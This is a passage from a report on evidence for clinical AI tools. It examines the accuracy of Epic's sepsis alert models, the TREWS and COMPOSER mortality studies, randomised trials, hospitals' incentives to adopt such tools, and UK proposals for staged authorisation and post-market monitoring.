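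An alert can only help a patient staff would otherwise have treated late. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. With an alert rate of 18%, it flagged about 38 patients for each one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, while the university's researchers used criteria from American public health agencies. One of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong in its own terms, but called a definition based on billing codes alone "imprecise" (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The timing of the prediction matters more than the definition of sepsis, because the first model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an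 infection. The university's 2024 study found that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

Performance also varied between hospitals and over time. In independent tests, the area under the curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. When COVID-19 arrived, the number of sepsis alerts jumped at 24 American hospitals (Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*).

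### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021 and released it in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the new model uses the international consensus definition of sepsis, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. The first large independent test appeared in February 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The new model's area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The new model was still fairly accurate (0.80 to 0.90) when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors first showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

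To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The table converts their results into numbers per 1,000 encounters:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that triggers an alert (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with sepsis | 41 | 64 | 35 | 18 |
| Patients flagged | about 190 | about 150 | about 85 | about 55 |
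| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 25 | 38 | 21 | 11 |
| Patients with sepsis not flagged | 16 | 26 | 14 | 7 |

A hospital in a position like Michigan's would miss far more than 40% of its sepsis cases if it copied Emory's threshold, so each hospital has to find its own threshold. The table also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

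Better accuracy does not show that patients benefit. Wong and colleagues did not measure the effect on deaths and say that researchers still need to. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new model, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

### A mortality estimate without randomisation

Supporters of sepsis alerts often cite a rival system, TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed. In 2022 they reported results from five hospitals where TREWS had monitored 590,736 patients. They analyzed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest, a relative reduction of 18.7% (Physician's Weekly). The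 difference was 4.5 points among patients whom the system also rated as high-risk. Several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which sells the system (Medical Xpress (2022)).

The study compared patients whose staff responded quickly to an alert with patients whose staff did not. Because all of them had an alert, it cannot show what happens when a hospital installs the system. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rates the study at serious risk of bias. Staff may respond faster on well-staffed shifts, when patients would do better anyway, or when an infection is obvious and easier to treat. They may also respond faster to the sickest patients, which would hide some of the benefit.

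The size of the effect is another reason for caution. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality. In a companion study, Katharine Henry and colleagues found that patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed had antibiotics ordered about 1.85 hours sooner. At 4% an hour, that would reduce deaths by about 7%. Fluids, closer observation and other parts of the response could explain some of the remaining difference, but so could better staffing or easier cases.

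A randomised trial could have settled this by showing alerts for half of the patients with sepsis and silencing alerts for the rest. The published figures imply a fall in mortality from 17.6% to 14.3%. If that were the true effect, about 3,900 patients with sepsis would have been enough to detect it reliably, and the five hospitals had 6,877. In practice the trial would need to be larger, because staff ignore some alerts.

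A study of another model, COMPOSER, at the University of California, San Diego, is somewhat stronger. The researchers compared deaths after the model was introduced with the number expected from earlier trends, seasons and the mix of patients, and found a relative reduction of 17%. But this is still a before-and-after comparison without a control group.

### What randomised trials have found

Few trials have tested AI sepsis alerts, and none has shown conclusively whether they save lives. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* examined 11 studies of alerts in emergency care. Only three measured the effects of using them, and two of these were the TREWS and COMPOSER studies. The third was a cluster-randomised trial at one centre in Thailand. When staff had the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival,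 compared with about 60% under usual care. Faster antibiotic treatment is a surrogate outcome, although it is better supported than most.

Epic's first model has some randomised evidence in its favour. In a five-month trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to usual care or to care in which the alert also went to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the usual care group. Epic cited these results in an interview about the Michigan findings (Healthcare IT News, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*). This is a fair reply, because the results show that an inaccurate model can still help if someone has the job of responding to it. But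 they come from one hospital, and much of the benefit may be due to the pharmacist. In a study of just over 200 emergency patients in Louisiana, the same model made little difference to the time to antibiotics (The Hospitalist, 2022).

The largest randomised trial of electronic sepsis alerts tested an alert based on three bedside signs, without machine learning: breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues introduced it to 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia in random order, covering about 60,000 patients, and published the results in December 2024. After adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with the alert. A hospital considering an AI alert should therefore compare it with a simple alert, which costs almost nothing to run, as well as with no alert.

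### Why hospitals did not wait

Regulators did not require hospitals to have proof of benefit. FDA clearance does not require outcome data, and a 2016 US law exempts certain decision support software from device regulation if clinicians can independently check the basis of its advice. FDA guidance from 2022 treats software that warns of sepsis as a device, but by then Epic's model was in hundreds of hospitals. The FDA authorised the first AI sepsis tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, in 2024.

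In Britain, medical device rules don't cover note-taking products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Companies can sell these products without any regulator checking them, but the NHS's own register accepts only suppliers whose products are class 1 devices.

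Epic's sepsis model was part of software its customers already had, so they did not have to choose it the way they would choose a drug or a scanner. Unlike competing products, it needed no new connection to the patient record. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models and that 79% of those hospitals got models from the supplier of their record system. A competing tool has to be enough of an improvement to justify a separate contract and installation, so hospitals do not necessarily adopt the most accurate one.

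The buyer of a clinical AI tool is often not the one who gains from it. Medicare pays a fixed sum for an admission, so a hospital keeps the saving if an alert shortens a patient's stay, but it earns nothing from the extra years a surviving patient lives. Similarly, NHS trusts would pay for CaRi-Heart now to prevent heart attacks decades later. In the United States, hospitals that use note-taking software gain from higher bills, which insurers pay. Companies have most reason to measure what the buyer will notice, usually time or revenue.

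Staff shortages make any promise of saved time attractive, and earmarked money, such as the AI Diagnostic Fund for chest X-ray tools, can't be spent on anything else. Purchases can also be very large. The NHS has arranged access to Microsoft Copilot for 500,000 staff, and its Midlands region has agreed a deal for note-taking software that will reach 1,239 general practices and more than 70,000 clinicians at 15 trusts, according to Robinson (2026), in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare*. If everyone gets the software at once instead of in random order, there is no comparison group.

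Software also changes faster than researchers can evaluate it. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and Michigan's results came three years later, when the company was already developing a replacement. The replacement came out in 2022, and the four-site test appeared three and a half years after that. A company can answer an unfavourable study by pointing out that it tested an old version, but this is less convincing when more than 100 organisations still use that version.

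Finally, nobody has a financial incentive to run the study. If a trial of an alert cost £300,000 and improved one trust's purchasing decision by £10,000, no trust would pay for it alone, even though the result would be worth £1.2 million across 120 trusts. The company could pay, but if the product already sells, a trial can only confirm what customers believe or reduce sales. The Michigan researchers worked for a hospital that used the model, which is probably why the study happened. Payers can create an incentive by making payment depend on evidence, as NICE does with conditional use and Germany does with apps.

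### How much evidence marketed tools have

In 2021 Kicky van Leeuwen and colleagues examined 100 CE-marked AI products for radiology and found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of them. They found 237 articles on the other 36, about two thirds of which concerned accuracy, the second level of Fryback and Thornbury's hierarchy. Only 18 products had evidence at the third level or above, which covers effects on diagnosis, treatment, patients or costs. The products' vendors had helped write or fund about half of the articles.

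An update by Noa Antonissen and colleagues, published in 2025, covered 173 products on the market in 2023. The share with peer-reviewed evidence had risen from 36% to 66%, but because the market had grown, the number without such evidence had fallen only from 64 to 59. A single accuracy study was enough for a product to count as having evidence. The 2026 study of FDA-authorised devices found that very few products reach the fifth rung.

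Hospitals could make up for some of this by testing products on their own patients. In the survey by Nong and colleagues, 61% of American hospitals that used predictive models reported checking the accuracy of at least some of them on their own data, and 44% reported checking at least some for bias. Oversight has since become more formal. In a December 2025 survey by the CHIME Foundation, which represents hospital IT leaders, 84% of responding organisations had an AI governance committee (ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm*). A committee can require local testing, but having one does not show that any testing has been done.

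### What the economic evaluations add

A 2025 systematic review in *npj Digital Medicine* by Rabie El Arab and Omayma Al Moosa found only 19 economic evaluations of clinical AI, covering cancer, heart disease, eye disease and infections. Most reported better health or lower costs, often because the software avoided unnecessary procedures, and several gave costs per QALY far below the usual thresholds. The reviewers thought the benefits might be overstated, because many studies left out the cost of infrastructure and few considered whether all groups of patients would gain.

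Models that assume a tool's performance never changes have been criticised. That assumption can mislead in either direction, since an update may improve the software while a change in the hospital's patients may make it perform worse, as happened to sepsis alerts during the pandemic.

A review of models is only as reliable as the models themselves. If each study assumes that every extra diagnosis leads to effective treatment, 19 studies will agree and may all be wrong. Researchers have little reason to publish a model of a product that turns out to be poor value, and companies have even less. A trial of HeartFlow, one of the rare cases in which someone checked a model's prediction, found no sign of the saving that NICE's model had predicted. The reviews therefore show that AI tools could be good value under plausible assumptions, but they are weak evidence that the tools hospitals have bought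 are good value in use.

### The case for adopting early

Waiting for trials also harms patients if the alert works, because some die each year whom it could have saved. For American hospitals, the alternative to an Epic alert is another way of screening. Guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis, and many hospitals already used cruder rules that raise even more false alarms. Epic says that its first model identified about 10% more patients with sepsis in time than one of these rules did.

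The benefit needed to justify an alert is also small. At Michigan's rates, the new model flags about 190 patients per 1,000 encounters. If checking each one takes ten minutes of a nurse's time at £50 an hour, the checks cost about £1,600. At £20,000 per QALY, they need to gain 0.08 QALYs to justify that cost. If each patient the alert saves gains 4 QALYs, it has to prevent one death in every 50,000 encounters, or about one in 150 of the sepsis deaths expected at Michigan. No trial could detect an effect that small, so a hospital that demanded proof of it would never adopt the alert.

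If the alert's benefit is small, an equally small harm would cancel it. Nurses who spend 32 hours checking flagged patients have less time for others, and some patients will get antibiotics they do not need. According to STAT, Epic's first model sent so many alerts that doctors tuned them out or hospitals turned them off, and staff who learn to ignore alerts may ignore a correct one. When an effect is too small to measure, hospitals cannot tell whether it is a benefit or a harm. The case for early adoption is therefore much stronger for tools that could plausibly have a large effect, which a trial can detect.

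Local monitoring can do only part of what trials do, though supporters of early adoption also argue that it can replace them. Michigan used its own records to show that its model was missing two thirds of cases, and a hospital that tracks alerts each month would notice a jump like the one in 2020. But monitoring normally measures accuracy, and a live alert can alter the data used to judge it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, so the patient may count as a correct prediction because of the alert. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem and would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals were already relying on the alerts for care.

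Trials do not have to be slow, however. MetroHealth randomised its patients in five months as part of ordinary quality improvement. A hospital that is unsure about an alert could show it for a random half of its patients and compare outcomes between the two groups. Patients would get access earlier than in a conventional trial, and the hospital would have a comparison group, which monitoring alone cannot provide.

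### What the National Commission recommended

Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. The commission reported a year later, after hearing from more than 12,000 people. Among respondents to its research, 73% disagreed that current regulation is enough to ensure safety and performance, 65% wanted more done after products go on sale, and 61% thought the requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient, according to HTN.

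The commission's main proposal on evidence is staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates of learner drivers. A new AI model would first be used under close supervision at healthcare providers able to manage it, and would get fuller authorisation once it was shown to be safe and to perform well in practice. This resembles NICE's conditional use, except that the decision is about permission to sell rather than value for money.

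The commission wants continuous monitoring of products after they go on sale, in proportion to each product's risks, benefits and uncertainties. Companies would report on performance more regularly and have a clear way to report a decline. Regulators could identify which AI devices are in use and which version of each, and the public could look up safety information, including incidents. The MHRA would gain stronger enforcement powers, with fines for companies that break the rules. The commission also thinks some products that companies now self-register as class I may need outside scrutiny before use.

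These changes would have helped with the first Epic model. Supervised use at a few hospitals might have exposed its weaknesses before hundreds of others switched it on, and version tracking would show which hospitals have yet to replace it. But a sepsis alert could meet every requirement for safety and accuracy and still prevent no deaths. In the foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the chairs write that any technology "has to prove its worth" and call for evidence of benefits. Whether staged authorisation produces that evidence will depend on whether the supervised hospitals must measure patient outcomes against a comparison group.

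Ministers have accepted all the recommendations but have committed only to exploring staged authorisation. The MHRA promised draft guidance by December on how companies should manage changes to AI devices, and a timetable for the rest by spring 2027. Its testing scheme for AI devices, AI Airlock, has opened a third phase devoted to monitoring after sale, with three years of funding (MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026)).

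Hospitals will also do some of the monitoring, though some struggled to collect basic data on their chest X-ray software. The commission proposes tools to help hospitals judge whether they are ready for a product, and contracts that state which risks the company manages and which the hospital manages. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, the charity that supported the commission's research, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the "capacity, skills and systems" to monitor AI on the scale now needed.
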